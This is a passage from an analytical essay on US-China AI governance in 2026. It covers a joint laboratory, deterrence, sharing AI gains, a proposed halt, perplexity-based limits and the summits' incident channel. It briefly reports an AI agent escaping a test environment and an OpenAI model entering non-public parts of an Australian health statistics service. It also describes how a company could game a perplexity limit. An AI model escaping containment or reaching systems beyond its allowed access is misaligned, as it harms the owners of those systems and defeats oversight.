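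An equal split would change the present balance, though. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so it would have to give up 43% of it to make them equal. China would keep its fivefold lead in factory robots. In the crude index from the discussion of export controls, with *w* as the weight on compute, the ratio of American to Chinese strength would then be

(1/5)^(1 − w)

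This is 0.45 if compute and factories matter equally, and 0.72 if compute is weighted at 0.8. To keep a balance, the United States would probably need more than half of the compute or a share of China's industrial capacity.

Either country might also take the results home and try to get ahead on its own. The proposal's main protection is the laboratory's quality, since a breakaway project would have to outdo the combined talent and money of both countries. There would also be little left to steal. But the breakaway project would start at the frontier, because it would have the joint model and researchers who had worked on it. If it secretly made progress 30% faster than the laboratory, it would be less than four months ahead after a year, and annual inspections might catch it before the lead mattered. If AI research had sped up so much that the laboratory made ten years of progress in one,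 the same 30% advantage would put the secret project three years ahead.

Each government would therefore have to verify that the other was not training a better model elsewhere or running more than its share of compute. Missing chips, unexplained electricity use and top researchers who stopped coming to work would be warning signs. Goldstein and Salib do not describe any inspections. If one country cheated, the other could shut it out of the laboratory but could not take back the model.

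Anthropic holds that democracies, not authoritarian governments, must lead in AI. This is the most serious objection to the joint laboratory, which would give the Chinese Communist Party the best available surveillance tools. Goldstein and Salib answer that the loser of a race could face annihilation, and that the United States would give up only "a shot at ruling the world". That is a good answer to fears of war but doesn't address repression, since the Party could use the model on its own citizens without threatening anyone abroad. Still, Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so refusing to share would not keep such tools from the Party for long.

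Other countries might be worse off. At present they can turn to China if American companies cut them off, or the other way round. If one laboratory supplied both powers, they might have no alternative supplier.

### Deterrence among several countries with their own AI

Several countries could instead build their own advanced AI, each able to retaliate if another tried to dominate it. This approach differs from MAIM, under which countries threaten AI projects before they are finished. Its closest parallel is the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's argument in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that the slow spread of these weapons could make war less likely, because no leader would risk nuclear retaliation.

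More rivals make a first strike harder. Suppose a country has a 90% chance of disabling any one rival's ability to retaliate. If the chances are independent, it would disable all of four rivals only 66% of the time. If retaliation caused a loss of 100 and the attack itself a loss of 10, the gain from success would have to be at least 22 to justify attacking one rival, and 68 to justify attacking four.

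But more countries mean more chances for an accident. If each had a 1% chance a year of losing control of its AI or attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one disaster in 20 years would be 33% with two countries and 63% with five. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, argued against Waltz that military organisations have accidents and follow their own interests. Waltz answered that the prospect of destruction makes governments careful. That is less reassuring for AI, since a developer may not know that its system is dangerous.

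A joint laboratory would reduce the number of projects that could go wrong, but a hidden flaw in its model would affect both countries at once. Separate projects would be less likely to share the same flaw. They would also need less inspection, because each country would mainly have to know that its own ability to retaliate would survive. Each would need to watch for the other building weapons or defences that could remove that ability. Tests might reveal such weapons or defences, but not cyberweapons.

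This arrangement would protect middle powers more than a joint laboratory would, if they had the resources for it. All countries outside the United States and China combined have acquired only about 18% of AI compute since 2022. Retaliation also does little to prevent economic dominance, because a rival's growth in any single year would not justify a war.

### Sharing the gains from AI

A government might tolerate a rival's lead in AI if it received a share of the gains. It could receive that share in several ways, which differ in how easily the leader could take it back.

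| Benefit | Example | How the leader could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Chinese companies use the best American models over the internet | Close their accounts |
| Compute | American companies deliver chips to Chinese data centres | Stop sending new ones, though the old ones keep working |
| Equity | A Chinese state fund owns 10% of an American AI company | Freeze the shares or block dividends |
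| Transfers | Washington pays Beijing a fixed share of American output | Stop paying |

The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would have AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. Companies might agree while such profits still seem unlikely, since the promise then costs them little. Because a company might refuse to pay once it had made those profits, the proposal would make the promise a legally binding contract. The contract could bind a company that has to obey a court, but not a government that could change the law.

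The transfer needed to keep the two economies in balance would be enormous. In the earlier case, the American economy grows from $30 trillion to $140 trillion in 20 years and China's from $20 trillion to $44 trillion. To keep their incomes at the original ratio of 1.5, the United States would have to pay China about $30 trillion a year by the end of that period, or 21% of its output. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and most have never met it.

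A smaller payment would be easier to honour. A fixed $500 billion a year would be about 1.7% of American output at first but less than 0.4% after 20 years. A dominant United States could easily afford that, and might keep paying to protect its reputation, but the payment would be too small to preserve the balance. A payment large enough to do so would give the United States a strong reason to stop paying, and China, by definition, could not effectively resist a dominant country.

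Such promises have failed before. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Shares and savings held abroad are also at risk. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Beijing could conclude from this that its shares in an American company would be worth little in a serious dispute.

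Benefits are more reliable if they arrive before anyone is dominant and stay in the country that receives them. Access to models is the easiest benefit to offer, but also the easiest to withdraw. If the United States instead helped China build $1 trillion of automated factories and they grew by 8% a year, they would be worth $4.7 trillion after 20 years, and no later Congress could take them away. But China could also use the factories to make weapons, so Washington would hesitate to help build them.

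China would notice at once if a payment did not arrive, but it would have more trouble telling whether American companies had understated their profits. Checking that would require audits of the companies' foreign subsidiaries and their dealings with each other. If the deal shared access to models, China would also have to know that American companies weren't keeping better ones for themselves.

The gains could also be shared with other countries, but the formula would matter a great deal. A fund that paid out by population would give about 17% to China and slightly more to India. Beijing might object that this did little to preserve its position, but if Washington and Beijing made a deal between themselves, other countries would have good reason to object to being left out.

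### A halt led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes stopping the race instead. The draft agreement would let people keep using existing AI but ban the development of more capable general systems, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its executive council, which could later admit others.

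The main limit is on the number of calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. The last column of the table shows how long a training run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips at half their maximum speed.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | One week to two years |
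| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |

Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The proposal's upper limit on training compute is 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. They set it low as a precaution because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. *Keep the Future Human* gives 10^27 FLOP as an example of a training limit, along with a separate limit on the compute used to run a model.

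**Finding the chips.** The coalition would trace sales, require owners to report their chips, monitor electricity use, protect whistleblowers and inspect sites at short notice. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need continuous physical access, though secure hardware might later reduce that need. The coalition would have to count old chips as well as new ones, because a secret project could use old ones. About 6,300 H100s could carry out 10^26 FLOP in six months, 100 times the limit. That number of chips is only about 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of those smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The project would need roughly nine megawatts of power, which a large factory might disguise, so inspectors would probably need information from someone who knew about the project.

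**Banning some research.** Better methods would erode this limit, as they would a MAIM red line based on compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could do after five years what would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 at the start. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave about two years' worth of improvement by itself. The draft would therefore ban research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect, while allowing work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. It would enforce this through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and by allowing only approved methods in monitored training. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so tracking them is conceivable.

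This part of the plan may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues say a halt would have to begin before anyone trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI research, because inspectors would otherwise have to control how people used existing models too. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main reason progress had been much faster since the summer. If he is right, a halt would now have to restrict some uses of today's models, which would require more intrusive inspections and give up more of the models' benefits.

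Other countries could join the agreement in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. Those that refused would face export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, then sanctions, and eventually measures to disrupt their AI projects. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. But disrupting a project in Russia or India would mean attacking a nuclear power, with the same risk of escalation as MAIM.

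The strongest political objection is that a halt would need too much surveillance. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring, but they expect a worse concentration of power without it, because perhaps one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research. The monitoring they propose would cover far fewer people than general surveillance, at least until ordinary computers became powerful enough to train dangerous systems.

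### How much growth would a halt give up?

The cost depends on how much later AI would have added to output. Suppose that without further AI progress, the United States would grow 2% a year and China 3.7%, and that wider use of existing models would eventually raise output by 7%, Goldman Sachs's ten-year forecast for AI as a whole. After 20 years the two economies would together produce about $92 trillion a year. They would produce $87 trillion if the gain were only 1.6%, Acemoglu's upper estimate, and $103 trillion if it were 20%.

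| Growth if AI development continued: US, China | Combined output after 20 years | Annual output lost to a 20-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, 7% | $217 trillion | $125 trillion |
| 3%, 4.7% | $104 trillion | $12 trillion |

A halt looks extremely expensive in the first row and fairly cheap in the second. Existing AI could also deliver more than 7%, since today's models are much more capable than those available when economists made many of their forecasts. Most firms that use AI still use it lightly, so hospitals, schools and factories could keep finding uses for it for years.

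A shorter halt would cost much less. If development stopped for five years and the economies then grew by 8% and 7%, they would produce $171 trillion after 20 years, about $46 trillion less than without a halt. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to learn how to control superintelligence.

They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. In economic terms, a 10% chance of losing $217 trillion of output is an expected loss of about $22 trillion, far less than the $125 trillion loss in the first row. The argument depends on counting extinction as much worse than the loss of output. This seems reasonable, because people could resume growth after a halt but could not recover from extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would need a much stronger reason to give up $125 trillion.

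Under a halt, the United States would also give up its lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, while China would keep its factories. At ordinary annual growth rates of 2% for the United States and 3.7% for China, China's economy would be nearly twice as large as America's after 20 years, measured at purchasing-power parity. That would fall well short of dominance, but it would make the deal hard to sell in Washington.

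### OpenAI's adjustable limits and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed less drastic limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that these limits should loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

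The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N)

A model that always gave the right token a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave it a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that better prediction underlies most of the abilities of modern AI. He published OpenAI's scores so that developers could start comparing results.

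Developers could reach a limit of this kind quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Developers would take about four months at the new pace to reach a limit set 0.05 below the current loss, compared with more than two years at the old pace. They would have to agree on the safeguards before reaching it.

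Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss measures only the first stage of training. It does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. These gains can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss could therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

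A company could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model trained never to use the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but a company might find subtler ones. To catch those, auditors would have to read the company's training code and data, and might have to retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

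Amodei's September essay proposes that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with access similar to an employee's, like the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. They could see a forbidden training run begin, whereas someone who tested only finished models might find out months later. Anthropic has committed to having such evaluators. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify who would check compliance, what the penalty would be or where the first limit should be set.

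Larsen and colleagues worry more about advances that companies discover but don't use. A company that stayed under a perplexity limit could keep improving its training methods in secret. If it later broke the limit, or the limit rose, it could catch up with the old trend very quickly. Spies could also steal the methods and use them elsewhere. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first step, because even a temporary delay gives safety researchers more time, and auditors could improve the rules as they went along. They would support it more strongly if it also limited new training methods, which would bring it closer to the draft halt.

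### What if Chinese developers do not join?

If American companies stopped at a limit while Chinese companies kept going, the Chinese companies would close their average lag in about seven months and could then move ahead. If American progress only slowed to half its normal speed, catching up would take about 14 months. Both estimates assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on copying American models. Some of it does, so the gap would probably close more slowly.

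Someone who wants a balance would welcome the first few months of this, since it would reduce the American lead without harming anyone. The danger would come later, because American companies would still have about seven times as much compute and might be able to retake the lead suddenly. If better methods triple training efficiency each year, 14 months of unused improvements could make their training 3.6 times as efficient. Beijing could regard that reserve as a threat even if every American model was under the limit.

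The kind of limit also affects whether China has a reason to join. If both countries had to stop at the same level of ability, China could catch up while the United States waited. If both had to advance at half their normal speed, China's seven-month lag would become 14 months. Beijing has little reason to accept the approach Amodei (2026) favors in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which is to slow down without giving up the American lead. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and calls for cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls.

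The Chinese state-run Global Times likewise describes the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve market dominance (*GT Economic Investigates*, 2026). Chinese experts in Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* argue that innovation should continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation. The American critic Karpf also distrusts the companies, and in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

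Some Chinese developers also seem less worried about superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and suggests that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, did warn in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but did not call for a slowdown.

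American politicians cite China's absence from a pause as a reason not to act. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China. One answer is to have American limits expire if Chinese models come too close. OpenAI showed that a short pause is possible without China when it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment. It said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the two governments should discuss slowing development even though they don't trust each other.

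Countries outside the agreement would catch up while the leaders waited, and some might refuse to follow rules they had no part in making. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a United Nations process on verification, with a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. Under this proposal, a body with wider support than any one coalition would have the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. Countries such as India and Brazil could find those limits more acceptable, but negotiations among nearly 200 governments would probably take years, and a perplexity limit might be only months away.

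## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to far less than a joint laboratory or a halt. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and they plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious accidents and to work towards lower tariffs on some ordinary goods, but they have not agreed to limit AI or to share it.

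### From Geneva to Beijing

In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment.

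Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also discussed working together on AI safety standards, but Stan reports they signed nothing on the subject. The US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up.

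Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has been the main American voice in these talks. In May he said he did not think they would be happening if China were ahead in AI (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He wanted to build American values into the safeguards and then "roll those out to the world". In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Two weeks before the Washington summit, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Bessent was thus offering Beijing cooperation on safety while telling Americans that they had to stay ahead. These positions are compatible, but together they give Beijing little reason to think that cooperation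 will narrow the gap.

### The Washington summit

On 20 September Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry later described a first AI dialogue, held as part of the regular trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). Economic officials therefore started the talks, although many of the dangers are military.

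After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments issued separate statements saying that they would hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese statements kept using "AI". The difference could cause confusion if the two governments ever negotiate limits, because "superintelligence" normally means AI far beyond today's systems.

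The leaders' public statements also differed. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Ten days earlier, Trump had called AI executives' requests for regulation a "hoax" and said the country needed only a strong president. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

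Xi asked for human control of AI but did not propose a limit on what it can do. That same month, his Foreign Ministry had dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown. China regulates AI at home more than the United States does, for example by requiring labels on AI-generated content, but those rules do not stop Chinese companies from building more capable models.

### Shenzhen and human control of military AI

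The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted about an hour. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention such an agreement. According to Xinhua, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence", energy and farm products.

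Bessent's descriptions of the agreement vary. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first refers to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" actions and operations. The difference matters because armies may want AI to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe a commander who approves a list of 1,000 targets that software chose and nobody checked. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

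The 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons was narrower than the Shenzhen agreement, but it is better documented because both governments put it in writing. For now, the Shenzhen agreement is best treated as an American account of a conversation.

### How the incident channel is meant to work

Bessent described the channel in a speech on 10 November. Either government could use it to promptly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). For example, if an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and got into a Chinese computer network, Washington would be expected to alert Beijing.

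During an internal exercise in June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack. If the same thing happened to a Chinese military network, officials in Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether it was an attack.

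A simple calculation shows how a call could help. Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in one of its networks and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is a deliberate attack. After a real accident, Washington would call 90% of the time. After an attack, it would call and pretend there had been an accident 50% of the time. If Washington calls, the chance that Beijing is under attack falls to

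(0.3 × 0.5)/(0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 19%

If Washington doesn't call, the chance rises to 68%. A channel can therefore make an innocent silence look worse than it would without one. Washington might not have called because the company hadn't noticed that its agent was missing, or hadn't yet told the government.

A call is more convincing if Washington also offers something an attacker would not want to give away, such as the agent's records and an explanation of how to shut it out. If Washington would offer this help 80% of the time after an accident but only 5% of the time after an attack, receiving it would lower the chance that the incident was an attack to about 3%. But Beijing could also learn a lot about American AI from the records, so Washington has a reason to hesitate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges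 that reveal nothing sensitive.

The governments have not said publicly who would answer a call, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, either side could still misread a technical failure as an attack. Before the summit, American and Chinese security experts proposed more specific rules, including red lines around nuclear systems and human control over serious cyberattacks.

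Staffing may matter as much as the rules. In 1995 Norway told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar operators. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin opened the case used to order a nuclear strike. An AI alert that reached a trade official in Beijing could similarly fail to reach the officers watching the network.

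There is no clear sign that the channel is operating. On 10 November Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Neither Bessent, in his remarks after Shenzhen, nor Xinhua, in its account of the meeting, said it had opened. The governments had also promised another round of the AI dialogue for November, but by 17 November they had not announced a date, and it is unclear whether the leaders' meeting was meant to count as that round.

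### Crisis communications between the two militaries

The September statements also covered the armed forces. China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details, and an agreement to sign a memorandum does not itself establish a working system.

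The two militaries already have a telephone link, set up in 2008, and agreements from 2014 on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. But Washington has struggled to get Beijing to use them in a crisis. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. China had cut off several kinds of military talks the year before, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

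Beijing has tended to treat such contacts as a reward for good relations, whereas Washington wants them most when relations are bad. An AI channel could suffer from the same disagreement. Automatic, routine alerts and regular test calls would be safer, because neither government could then easily present silence as a diplomatic protest. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency.

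### The Board of Trade

The Board of Trade, which grew out of the May summit, is a forum where the two governments negotiate over selected goods. Its first task is to identify about $30 billion of imports in each direction for lower tariffs. The goods are deliberately ones that are unimportant to national security, such as farm products and holiday decorations. A separate Board of Investment is to cover issues such as American companies' access to the Chinese market and more predictable treatment of Chinese companies.

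The two governments disagree about when the Board of Trade began work. The White House said it began operating at the September summit, but China's Commerce Ministry said its first meeting took place by video on 13 November, as Ng reports. Six days after that meeting, Trump credited the board in Shenzhen with bringing "greater balance" to trade. The leaders announced no tariff cuts in Shenzhen and deferred them to Miami.

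Thirty billion dollars is only about 0.1% of American output and 0.16% of Chinese output. If both countries cut their tariffs on these goods by ten percentage points, importers on each side would save about $3 billion a year.

The equal amounts of trade probably make the deal easier to accept, since Grieco's worry about relative gains would not arise if both sides gained the same. Equal trade does not guarantee equal gains, but each leader can tell people at home that the other got no more than he did.

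### What the two governments left out

Nothing in the published statements limits how capable either country's AI may become. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the AI dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. As Bessent describes the agenda, the two sides expect to compare how they test advanced models before release, but this would not oblige either to hold back a model that fails. China's public summary mentions only risks and benefits in general.

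The AI talks have not covered chips. Washington decides on its own which chip exports to license, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting it announced tighter limits on rented computing power. The published record also contains no plan to share the income from AI or to give China access to American models.

Neither government has promised not to seek dominance. The phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability" comes closest, and in Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for it. But the phrase does not mention AI, and a country could claim to support stability while building an overwhelming lead. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, was friendly but committed neither side to anything when he told the audience at Bessent's speech that China's "great rejuvenation" and making America great again "can complement each other" (Sedensky (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott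 Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*).

After Shenzhen, however, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Washington could keep that lead and still make the promise of restraint that Patell and Guest propose, but it has not made that promise.

### China's plans for global rules

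China has made its larger proposals to all countries. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Beijing offered Shanghai as the headquarters. China also promises to help developing countries build their own AI.

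Critics see this as a bid for influence. The passage on coercive measures is plainly aimed at American export controls, and a body based in Shanghai could spread technical standards that suit Chinese companies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Critics also worry that China's emphasis on national sovereignty would protect governments that use AI for censorship.

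The proposals would serve Chinese interests, but countries such as Kenya and Indonesia have their own reasons to want cheap models and a say in the rules. A harder objection to answer is that general support for equal development would do little to restrain China, which could endorse every principle and still race for dominance in AI.

Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, on the same day that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). So Trump will discuss AI with Beijing directly but does not want a global body to set rules for American companies.

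### Why the harder measures stalled

The two governments have accepted measures that do not change the balance of power between them. A warning about an escaped AI agent protects both, and cheaper holiday decorations give neither a strategic advantage. Limits on capability, wider access to chips and a share of AI income would all change who is ahead, and none of these proposals has made progress. Concern about relative gains would explain this pattern, but so might several other factors.

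Neither government can yet inspect the other's data centres, which is a good explanation for the absence of capability limits. The lack of means to verify explains the rest of the record less well. Bessent says the leaders agreed on human involvement, even though nobody can easily check whether a Chinese or American commander really made a decision. Customs officers can count shipments of rare earths, but China still requires licences for seven of them, and American negotiators were still pressing for better supplies in November. Beijing seems to be keeping these controls because they give it leverage.

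Distrust affects all dealings between Washington and Beijing on AI, including the accusations about distillation. It can't be fully separated from concern about power, because each government distrusts the other mainly for what it might do with an advantage. Both have accepted agreements under which they would lose little if the other side broke its word.

Domestic politics has probably mattered a great deal on the American side. Trump opposes most AI regulation at home, so he might refuse a limit even if China accepted it and let inspectors in. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that trade in farm goods is an easier subject for Trump after his party's losses in the midterm elections. A different president might bargain differently. Xi is committed to technological self-reliance, which helps explain why China has held up chips that Washington was willing to sell.

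Those chip sales are the main exception to the pattern, because they would have narrowed the American lead and it was Beijing that held back. Fear of dependence can therefore block even a measure that would help the country that is behind.

Three summits are a short record, and governments often start with modest measures. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and did not sign their first agreements limiting strategic weapons until 1972. The AI channel could be a similar first step. But if AI is already speeding up its own development, Washington and Beijing may not have nine years to move from warning each other about accidents to limiting what they build.
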